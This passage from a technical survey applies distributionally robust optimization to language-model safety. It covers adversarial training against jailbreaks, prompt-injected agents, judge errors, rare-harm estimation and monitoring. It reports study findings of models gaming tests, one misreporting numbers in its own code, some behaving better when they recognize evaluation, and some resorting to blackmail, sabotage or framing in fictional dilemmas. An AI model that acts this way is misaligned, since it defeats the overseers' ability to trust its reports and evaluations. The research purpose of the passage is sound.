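The training data contain harmful prompts $x_i$, each with a desired response $y_i$ and an undesired response $\hat y_i$. An existing training method first finds a small change $\delta_i$ to the prompt's embeddings that makes the undesired response more likely. In one version, the loss is

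$$L_i = \log\pi_\theta(\hat y_i\mid x_i+\delta_i)-\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i+\delta_i).$$

Ordinary adversarial training minimizes the average of these losses. WARDEN replaces the average with

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\left\{\lambda\varepsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\right)\right\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the radius and $\kappa$ is a penalty that keeps the calculation stable. The sum $\lambda+\kappa$ has the same role as $\gamma$ in the earlier formula for exponential weights. One variant learns $\lambda$ gradually along with the model, and another recomputes the best $\lambda$ at every step.

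Zhang, Birrell and colleagues added WARDEN to three existing methods (CAT, CAPO and MixAT). They tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against direct harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and two automated attacks. The table shows the average success rate of the attacks and the models' scores on 40 simple, harmless queries.

| Model and base method | Attack success, base method | Attack success, with WARDEN | Harmless queries, base method | Harmless queries, with WARDEN |
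|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT, learned $\lambda$ | 6.3% | 0% | 100% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT, recomputed $\lambda$ | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0% | 0.1% | 85% | 97.5% |

WARDEN reduced successful attacks most where the base method had left many of them. On Zephyr, however, it also halved the model's score on harmless queries. The results depended heavily on the strength of the reweighting. With $\lambda$ fixed at 5, attacks on Mistral succeeded 53.6% of the time, more often than with no reweighting. The best radius for that model was about 0.1, which lets the hardest tenth of the examples take up to about 26% of the weight. Larger radii gave worse protection.

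The safety tests used only 40 harmful requests. If these were a random sample, zero successes in 40 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%, at 95% confidence.

WARDEN's ball contains only reweightings of the attacks that training generates. Training searches for new embeddings, but only near harmful requests already in the data. An attack that spreads its purpose over several innocent-looking messages, or places an instruction in a document, may be far from all of these requests and so outside the ball. Protection did carry over to some attacks outside the ball, since training with CAT and CAPO altered embeddings while the test attacks altered text. However, Zhang and colleagues warn that reweighting may not protect against substantially different attacks.

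### Users who respond to the system

Ordinary users react to a model too. They reword requests that it refuses, and bring it harder tasks when it does well. Luo and Mehrotra (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, let the ambiguity set vary with the decision. Leaving out a term for known costs, their problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}(\theta)}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[\ell(\theta,z)].$$

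One of their examples is a newsvendor whose choice of price affects demand. Similarly, the developer's choice of assistant version can affect which prompts people send, and this can change which version is safer. The developer's earlier limits allowed up to 20% ambiguous and 3% hostile prompts, which gave worst-case harm rates of 0.178% for the original version and 0.139% for the retrained one. But the retrained version might refuse more requests, and people might respond by rewording and resending them until hostile prompts reach 6% of its traffic. Its worst-case harm rate would then be 0.197%, making the original version the better choice. The two versions have equal worst-case harm rates when hostile prompts make up about 5% of the retrained version's traffic.

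Luo and Mehrotra show that duality still works for moment, Wasserstein and divergence sets whose limits depend on the decision. Their main results assume that every decision has the same finite list of possible outcomes, although a decision can give some of them zero probability. The resulting problems are often nonconvex and need global optimization, which is impractical for a neural network's weights. A developer choosing between two finished versions avoids this difficulty because they only have to calculate each version's worst case.

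Finding out how $\mathcal{U}(\theta)$ depends on $\theta$ is harder. Past releases provide some evidence, but each shows only how users responded to one model. Luo and Mehrotra mention work by Lee and colleagues on a newsvendor who re-estimates demand as decisions change it, which gives conditions under which the process converges. A developer who retrains on each month's traffic is in a similar cycle but has no particular reason to expect those conditions to hold.

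### Agents that change what they see next

An agent can change its later inputs within a single task. If it opens a suspicious web page, it may read an instruction that affects all its later actions. A Markov decision process, the framework used earlier to limit average cost, can describe such a task if the planner knows the probabilities of the next state. A robust Markov decision process replaces those probabilities with ambiguity sets. If $V(s)$ is the lowest worst-case expected cost from state $s$ to the end of the task, then

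$$V(s)=\min_a\left\{c(s,a)+\sup_{P\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}[V(s')]\right\},$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$. The planner starts with the final states and works backwards.

This calculation requires rectangularity, which means that the distribution chosen in one state doesn't restrict which distributions are possible in any other. Otherwise the worst distribution for the current step depends on those chosen in other states, and the planner can't solve the problem one step at a time.

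Suppose an agent reads ten web pages, each with a 1% chance of containing an instruction that manipulates it. An attacker can raise the chance to 10% on only one page, of its choice. The chance of at least one manipulation is then 17.8%. The rectangular version drops the one-page limit and sets every page to 10%, which gives 65.1%. This is still a valid upper bound, but it is so high that an agent relying on it might avoid useful work. The rectangular version does capture the effect of the agent's choices, since reading only three pages lowers its figure to 27.1%.

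Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, study a related problem in the control of physical systems. At each step, the environment chooses a distribution of disturbances from a Wasserstein ball, based on the system's state and the controller's chosen action. The controller tries to keep the system in a safe region with at least a stated probability. This setup covers disturbances whose distribution changes over time, but it is overly cautious when the distribution is unknown and fixed. Chen and colleagues accept that caution because requiring a fixed distribution makes the problem intractable.

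Their method needs a known function that gives the next state from the current state, the action and a bounded disturbance. No such function exists for the next web page or a person's next reply. Strictly, a language agent's state is everything it has read so far, so states rarely repeat and the developer cannot estimate a separate ambiguity set for each one. The method is more promising for a small workflow with known states, such as whether the agent has read untrusted text and whether it has permission to make payments. Even then, the next step may depend on details of the text that these states leave out.

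### Errors in the loss

All these methods find the worst case for the loss that the developer measures. Let $\ell$ be the true loss and $\hat\ell$ the loss according to an automated judge. Then

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat\ell]+\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell-\hat\ell].$$

DRO normally calculates only the first term on the right. The second term is the maximum amount by which the judge can understate the average loss. A judge that works well on the original data may do much worse on new inputs.

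Suppose 10 of 10,000 logged answers are harmful. The judge flags five of them, along with 20 harmless ones, and the developer lets each answer's weight rise by a factor of up to 400. The calculated worst case puts all the weight on the 25 flagged answers, which gives a harm rate of 100% when the correct figure is 40%. Training on these weights would put 80% of the weight on false alarms and none on the five harmful answers that the judge missed. Without the false alarms, the calculated worst case would be 20%, half the correct figure.

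Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a judging error of this kind at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tried to select examples of an AI agent behaving well in ethical dilemmas with the preference model that scores answers during ordinary training. This worked worse than asking a language model to check the behaviour. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated for these situations, which differed from the ordinary chats that made up most of the safety training at the time.

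People can also misjudge a new model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes test runs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. When peralice skimmed the runs, the model's explanations made it seem that the automated grader had wrongly accused it of cheating, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. A judge's error rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompts, so the developer has to recheck it for each new version of the model.

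### Models that recognize tests

Even a perfect judge can grade only the behaviour it is shown. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, the nominal data cover only its behaviour under testing. Reweighting these data cannot reveal behaviour that appears only when the model believes its users are real.

Current models can often tell tests from real conversations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 real conversations. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best within its family. However, a model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks, or may not act on that recognition.

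The evidence is mixed on whether models act on their awareness of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. It also cites a study by Schoen and colleagues in which similar edits to a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions.

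Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use, which is the opposite of the usual worry. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong.

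Fable 5.2 is a more worrying example. In a test environment that allowed cheating, it cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The added line gives a clue to what the test measures, which may explain why the result differs from Hsu and Arnesen's. The experiment covered only one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

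If a developer saw only the 7% rate, allowing each run a weight of up to 5 would give a worst case of about 35%, just above the 34% rate. But both rates come from tests, and we don't know whether either matches the rate in real use.

Anthropic's audits suggest that the problem is growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticizes the company for saying little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a developer can't use the percentage to correct the measured harm rate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined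 to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test.

More realistic tests may help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* builds its tests from real, de-identified conversations with a recent model. This gives the new model fewer clues that it is being tested and makes the nominal distribution more like the distribution it will face in deployment.

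### Training that aims to generalize broadly

DRO protects against distributions the developer can describe. A rival approach teaches a model general reasons for behaving well, in the hope that they carry over to situations nobody described. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on fictional dilemmas in which Claude Sonnet 4 could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases.

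The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, which lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. They then tried a much less similar dataset, in which users faced the dilemmas and the AI advised them. This achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million.

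The difference was clearer in the separate audits, where training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour and the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial dilemmas and had a blackmail rate near zero. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

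DRO could have the same problem, because even the worst mixture of test-like dilemmas contains only test-like dilemmas. A model could have had a low worst-case loss on them and still produced the poor audit results. However, Kutasov and colleagues did not compare their methods with DRO, so the experiment doesn't show that broad training would beat DRO with a well-chosen ambiguity set.

Before the usual alignment training, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models given identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. Reweighting examples in the alignment loss would not address a difference that came from the earlier documents.

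Broad training comes with no stated set of situations in which it works, and small changes to the data can undo most of the benefit. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as before training. They also found that models described their own beliefs differently from "Claude's" beliefs, a sign that they had not fully adopted the intended character. The experiments used older models, and the researchers do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating. Anthropic applied the techniques to every production model from Opus 4.5 up to May 2026. If it continued to do so, the techniques did not prevent Fable 5.1's 57% cheating rate in peralice's environment.

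Models' ability to recognize tests makes all these results harder to interpret. The EvalDetectBench paper by Li and colleagues cites Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of tests rose from 20% to 80% during training. Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate may therefore partly reflect familiarity with that kind of test. The separate audits are tests too, so recognition may also have contributed to the better score of the model trained on advice.

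## Bounding harm for a stated distribution of prompts

A developer who can state a distribution of prompts, and sample from it, can bound the harm rate on it without measuring distances between texts. DRO then extends the bound to nearby distributions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two sources of randomness in such a rate: which prompt arrives, and which answer the model happens to give. If $h(x)$ is the probability that the answer to prompt $x$ is harmful, the harm rate under a prompt distribution $P$ is

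$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[h(x)].$$

Some methods study $h(x)$ for one prompt, and others study how it varies across prompts.

### One prompt, many possible answers

Many safety tests sample only one answer per prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 answers per request were randomly sampled, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

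Sampling this many answers is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw $k$ answers $y_i$ from a modified version of the model, $q$, that gives harmful answers more often, and correct for the difference:

$$\hat h(x) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,\mathbf{1}[y_i\text{ is harmful}],$$

where $\pi$ is the original model. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times likelier under $q$ counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

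The estimate is correct on average if $q$ can produce every answer that $\pi$ can, but it is not an upper bound. If $q$ rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that $\pi$ gives, most runs will not sample it and their estimates will be too low.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on $h(x)$ that is certain to hold for the judge used. The method treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. It searches this tree and adds the probability of each harmful branch it finds to a running total, which can never exceed $h(x)$. The search favours branches that look likely to become harmful. If the search is poor, the bound is weaker but still valid.

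This method gave a lower bound of about 1.3 in a million on the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would give a harmful answer to a question about robbing a bank, using a budget of 1,000 tokens and one sampling setting. Ordinary sampling with the same budget produced about 35 answers, none harmful, so the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a rate, ran from 0 to 10%. The lower bound proves that harmful answers are possible, but a safety case needs an upper bound, which is still 10%.

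*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability from both sides. Its algorithm repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished answer and automatically checks each finished one. If it has found harmless answers with a total probability of 80% and harmful ones with 5%, the remaining 15% could be harmless or harmful, so $h(x)$ is between 5% and 20%. The bounds are valid whenever the search stops, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of expansion resolves every answer above a given probability in fewer steps.

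The tests covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 adversarial prompts per task. A prompt counts as risky if the probability of a violation is above 10%, and as safe otherwise. Some prompts remain undecided because the lower bound on this probability is below 10% and the upper bound is above it.

| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
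|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

On toxic text, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. BEAVER is much less useful for proving that a model is safe. For Qwen3-4B, it found that the average probability of toxic text was between 9.2% and 31.6%, which left more than a fifth of the probability unresolved even though answers were at most 32 tokens long. To show that the probability is no more than 1 in 10,000, the search could leave at most 0.01% unresolved, and the number of possible answers grows rapidly with length.

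Reading a model's reasoning does not replace checking its answers. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled chains of reasoning from two models on the coding task. When the draft code in a chain passed the check, the final answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

### From single prompts to a distribution

Wadhwa and colleagues draw the 300 prompts at random from all combinations of a set of requests and a set of adversarial system prompts, so a Clopper–Pearson interval can bound the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution. In a test of leaking private email addresses, that share is at least 42% for every model, with 95% confidence. For toxic text, the lower bound is 14% for Qwen3-4B and between 83% and 90% for the three models that did worst.

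These bounds count undecided prompts as not risky, but a safety claim requires counting them as risky. For Qwen3-4B, 158 of the 300 prompts were not certified safe, which gives an upper bound of about 58%. The risky share is therefore between 14% and 58%, a range that applies only to this mixture of requests and system prompts.

Angell and colleagues use their estimates to forecast the worst prompt in a larger sample. If a share $F(\tau)$ of prompts have $h(x)\le\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. If one prompt in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, 1,000 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. In a test on 7,725 reworded requests, with 30% used for estimation and 70% for testing, the forecasts were accurate. But the split was random, so most test prompts probably had other versions of the same request in the estimation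 set, and the result is weak evidence that the forecasts would be accurate for new kinds of request.

The rewordings also show that a bound for one prompt doesn't carry over to its paraphrases. Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance after a harmless-looking rewording.

RareTrap, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimates rare failures across prompts and needs only the model's answers. It defines its own prompt distribution by converting random numbers into 40 tokens, using the embeddings of a separate "surrogate" model. It then looks for extreme behaviour in stages. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the failure was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The longest tenth of responses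 to 1,000 random prompts had at least 878 tokens. The algorithm made random changes to those prompts, keeping only changes that still led to responses of that length. The longest tenth of the new responses had at least 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth in the next stage had at least 8,118. In the last stage, 33.5% reached 20,000. The estimated probability is

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.335 \approx 0.034\%.$$

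This took 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with the same number of queries would have found about one such response. The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort was 1.3%. Eshra and colleagues also tested ten open-weight models. RareTrap agreed with direct sampling in the four settings where they compared the two methods, but they did not check its accuracy for much rarer events.

The estimate depends as much on the prompt distribution as on the model. For Nemotron Nano 9B, it was 54.5% with the model's own embeddings and 0.93% with those of Qwen3-0.6B. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the figures for comparing models on a common distribution, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. DRO cannot extend the figures to deployment, because an ordinary user's prompt has almost no probability under either distribution.

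### Certificates for judges and filters

These methods rely on an automatic judge, so an upper bound on the true harm rate has to include the judge's error rate $e$. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound $e$ using the same labelled data that trained the judge. Ordinarily this would be unsafe, since a judge can memorize its training data. PAC-Bayes theory allows for this by charging for the information needed to describe what the judge learned. In a slightly looser form than theirs, the bound is

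$$e \;\le\; \hat e + \sqrt{\frac{K+\ln\big((2+\sqrt{2n})/\beta\big)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat e$ is the error rate on the $n$ training examples, $K$ grows with the length of the description, and the bound holds with probability $1-\beta$.

The method therefore starts from an existing safety judge and changes very few numbers. For one 8-billion-parameter judge, the smallest change takes 80 bits to describe, which makes $K$ about 63. At 95% confidence, the bound on the error rate is then 21 percentage points above the measured rate with 792 examples, and about 1 point above it with 300,567. Standard LoRA fine-tuning on the larger dataset takes 0.8 million to 28 million bits to describe and gives no useful bound.

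Lamb and colleagues tested five judges on four datasets. On BeaverTails, the largest, the best certificates for each judge put an upper bound of 16.9% to 22.6% on the error rate. Even if the judge with the lowest bound flagged nothing, the harm rate could therefore be as high as 16.9%. The guarantee also requires future answers to come from the same model, settings and prompt distribution as the labelled ones, and Lamb and colleagues leave distribution shift outside its scope.

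A guardrail classifier tries to detect harmful prompts or answers so that a system can block them. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) certify only the classifier's last step, which computes a weighted sum of the text's internal representation and compares it with a threshold. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded their representations of 10,000 toxic texts. They drew boxes around these representations and calculated the lowest score anywhere in each box. In every configuration, the boxes included points that the classifier would pass as harmless. This is unsurprising because some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes already scored below the threshold.

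Kezins and colleagues also fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the representations and calculated how much of its probability lies above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced false alarms and misses, this was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. The certificate applies to the fitted mixture, which may differ from real text. At the same threshold, the Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic texts in a separate sample. If that sample is representative, the true miss rate is probably below 3%, so most of the 20% of the Llama mixture that falls below the threshold is due to a poor fit. The certificate doesn't cover types of harm missing from the 10,000 texts.

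### From a measured rate to a bound under shift

Suppose the developer has an upper bound $p$ on the harm rate under $P$, and deployment multiplies the frequency of each prompt by a weight $r(x)$. If no weight exceeds $M$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \mathbb{E}_P[r\,h] \le M\,\mathbb{E}_P[h] \le Mp.$$

A harm rate of 1 in 10,000 can therefore become at most 1 in 5,000 if no prompt becomes more than twice as common.

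If no prompt can become more than $M$ times as likely, the worst-case average harm is the average over the worst $1/M$ of prompts, known as CVaR. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) applies the same cap while holding the distribution of some variables fixed. In a hospital, for example, doctors may order different tests while the patients stay the same. A developer could keep the mix of topics fixed and let only the languages within each topic change. The upper bound on harm is then lower than if everything could change.

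A chi-squared ball limits the average squared change in the weights instead of the largest weight. The earlier formula for these balls requires the variance of the loss. Since $h(x)$ is between 0 and 1, $h^2\le h$, so its variance is at most $p(1-p)$ when $p$ is the exact harm rate. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] \;\le\; p+\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}.$$

The bound still holds when an upper confidence limit replaces the exact rate $p$, as long as the right-hand side increases with $p$. It does for small harm rates and the radii considered here.

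At $\rho=1$ and $p=0.0001$, the result is 0.0101, or about 1 in 100. A radius of 1 allows half of the traffic to disappear while the other half doubles. It also allows a rare set of prompts to become 101 times as common, which is what happens in the worst case.

| Measured harm rate | No prompt more than twice as common | Chi-squared radius 0.01 | Chi-squared radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2.0% | 10.9% |
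| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.42% | 3.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.11% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.010% | 0.10% |

Because of the square root, reducing the measured rate by a factor of 100 reduces the bound at radius 1 by a factor of only about 10. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 at that radius requires a measured rate of about 1 in 100 million. Establishing that measured rate at 95% confidence would take about 300 million test prompts with no failures.

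Estimating the chance of a harmful answer for individual prompts can tighten the bound. If every prompt has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the variance of $h$ is zero and changing the mix of prompts has no effect. If one prompt in 10,000 always draws a harmful answer and the rest never do, the bound of 1% at radius 1 is exact. Sampling one answer per prompt cannot distinguish these cases, but repeated sampling or importance sampling can. The developer may then be able to replace $p(1-p)$ with a smaller estimate of the variance, plus an allowance for estimation error.

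For graded losses and other f-divergences, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* includes a general dual formula:

$$\sup_{D_f(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \inf_{\lambda\ge0,\;\eta}\left\{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\left[f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\right)\right]+\lambda\rho+\eta\right\},$$

where $f^*(s)=\sup_{t\ge0}\{st-f(t)\}$. Any positive $\lambda$ and any $\eta$ give a valid upper bound when the average under $P$ is exact. A poor choice makes the bound too high but never too low.

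### The smallest shift that breaches a limit

As in robust satisficing, a developer can start from a harm limit instead of a radius. For a limit $c>p$, solving the two formulas for the size of the shift gives

$$M^*=\frac cp,\qquad \rho^*=\frac{(c-p)^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

Any shift that breaches the limit must make some prompt more than $M^*$ times as common and have a chi-squared divergence above $\rho^*$. With a measured rate of 1 in 10,000 and a limit of 1 in 1,000, $M^*$ is 10 and $\rho^*$ is 0.0081.

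*Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) uses the smallest shift that causes a breach as a general measure of a system's stability. A related measure by Gupta and Rothenhäusler is the smallest Kullback–Leibler shift that would reverse the sign of an estimated parameter. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes such measures as more intuitive than a worst-case loss because they don't require choosing a radius in advance.

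As with worst-case harm rates, which version of the assistant looks better depends on what may change. For a limit of 0.1%, the comparison is as follows:

| | Original version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal harm rate | 0.068% | 0.083% |
| $M^*$, reweighting single answers | 1.47 | 1.20 |
| $\rho^*$, reweighting the three prompt types | 0.0042 | 0.0074 |
| Hostile share at that smallest shift | 1.64% | 1.84% |

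A higher $M^*$ or $\rho^*$ means a more stable version. The $\rho^*$ for types uses the variance of their harm rates instead of $p(1-p)$.

In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) allow both reweighting and changes to the data points themselves. They use the stability measure to compare models and find influential features. Applying it to prompts would again require a distance between texts.

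Namkoong and colleagues also show that stability against a large deterioration is harder to estimate. With rare harms, even the starting rate is uncertain. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95% interval for the rate is about 0.048% to 0.184%. For a limit of 1%, $\rho^*$ is then between 0.036 and 0.19, and a safety case should use the lower value.

### Stress tests and monitoring

The smallest shift that pushes harm above the bound may be one that could never happen. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) give the example of a diagnostic model whose worst 20% subpopulation is one where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. Their method instead has the planner name what can change, such as how often doctors order a test, and then searches for the most damaging change within stated limits. Reweighting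 the data can give very noisy estimates of the loss after a shift, so for small shifts the method uses an approximation based on how the loss starts to change as the shift moves away from zero. In an image task, this approximation found more damaging shifts than reweighting did and estimated accuracy more reliably.

For the assistant, the developer could let the odds of a hostile prompt change while the other two types of prompt keep their relative shares. The original version reaches the 0.1% limit when these odds rise by about 65%. It is easier for a reviewer to judge whether such a rise is plausible than to judge a radius of 0.0042.

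A developer can use the same figure to set an alarm on the number of hostile prompts. In 10,000 prompts, about 100 are hostile under the nominal mix and about 164 at the limit. If the alarm is set at 130, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a shift that has reached the limit are both below 1%. This assumes that prompts are independent and that the hostile ones are counted correctly. Hostile prompts must also remain as dangerous as they were in testing.

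Monitoring can show that traffic has left a ball around the stated distribution, but it usually can't show that traffic is still inside. Individual prompts rarely repeat, so the developer has to compare how often broad types of prompts appear. Grouping prompts this way can hide a shift but never exaggerate it. For example, if attackers all switch to the most effective known technique, the mix of types stays the same.

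*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) documents a similar problem with mathematics questions. A standard correction for observed differences overestimated performance on altered questions, especially when the changes required different reasoning. A worst-case bound that allowed for unobserved differences reached the true performance only when those differences were assumed to be large enough.

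### When deployment leaves the ball

Once deployment leaves the ball, the harm rate may still be low, but the certificate is no longer evidence of that.

If the new traffic contains only prompts that could have occurred under $P$, the developer can recalculate the bound with a larger $M$ or $\rho$. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 under $P$, increasing the chi-squared radius from 1 to 4 raises the bound from about 1% to about 2%. The developer also needs an upper limit on the actual shift, which monitoring by type cannot supply.

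Increasing $M$ or $\rho$ does not extend the bound to prompts with zero probability under $P$, but the developer can still bound the overall harm rate by limiting these prompts' share of traffic, $s$. If the remaining traffic has a harm rate of at most $B$, the overall rate is at most $(1-s)B+s$. With $B=1.01\%$, keeping the overall rate below 1.1% requires showing that prompts outside $P$'s support make up no more than about 1 in 1,100.

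The developer also has to measure $p$ again whenever the model, its system prompt, its sampling settings or the standard for a harmful answer changes.
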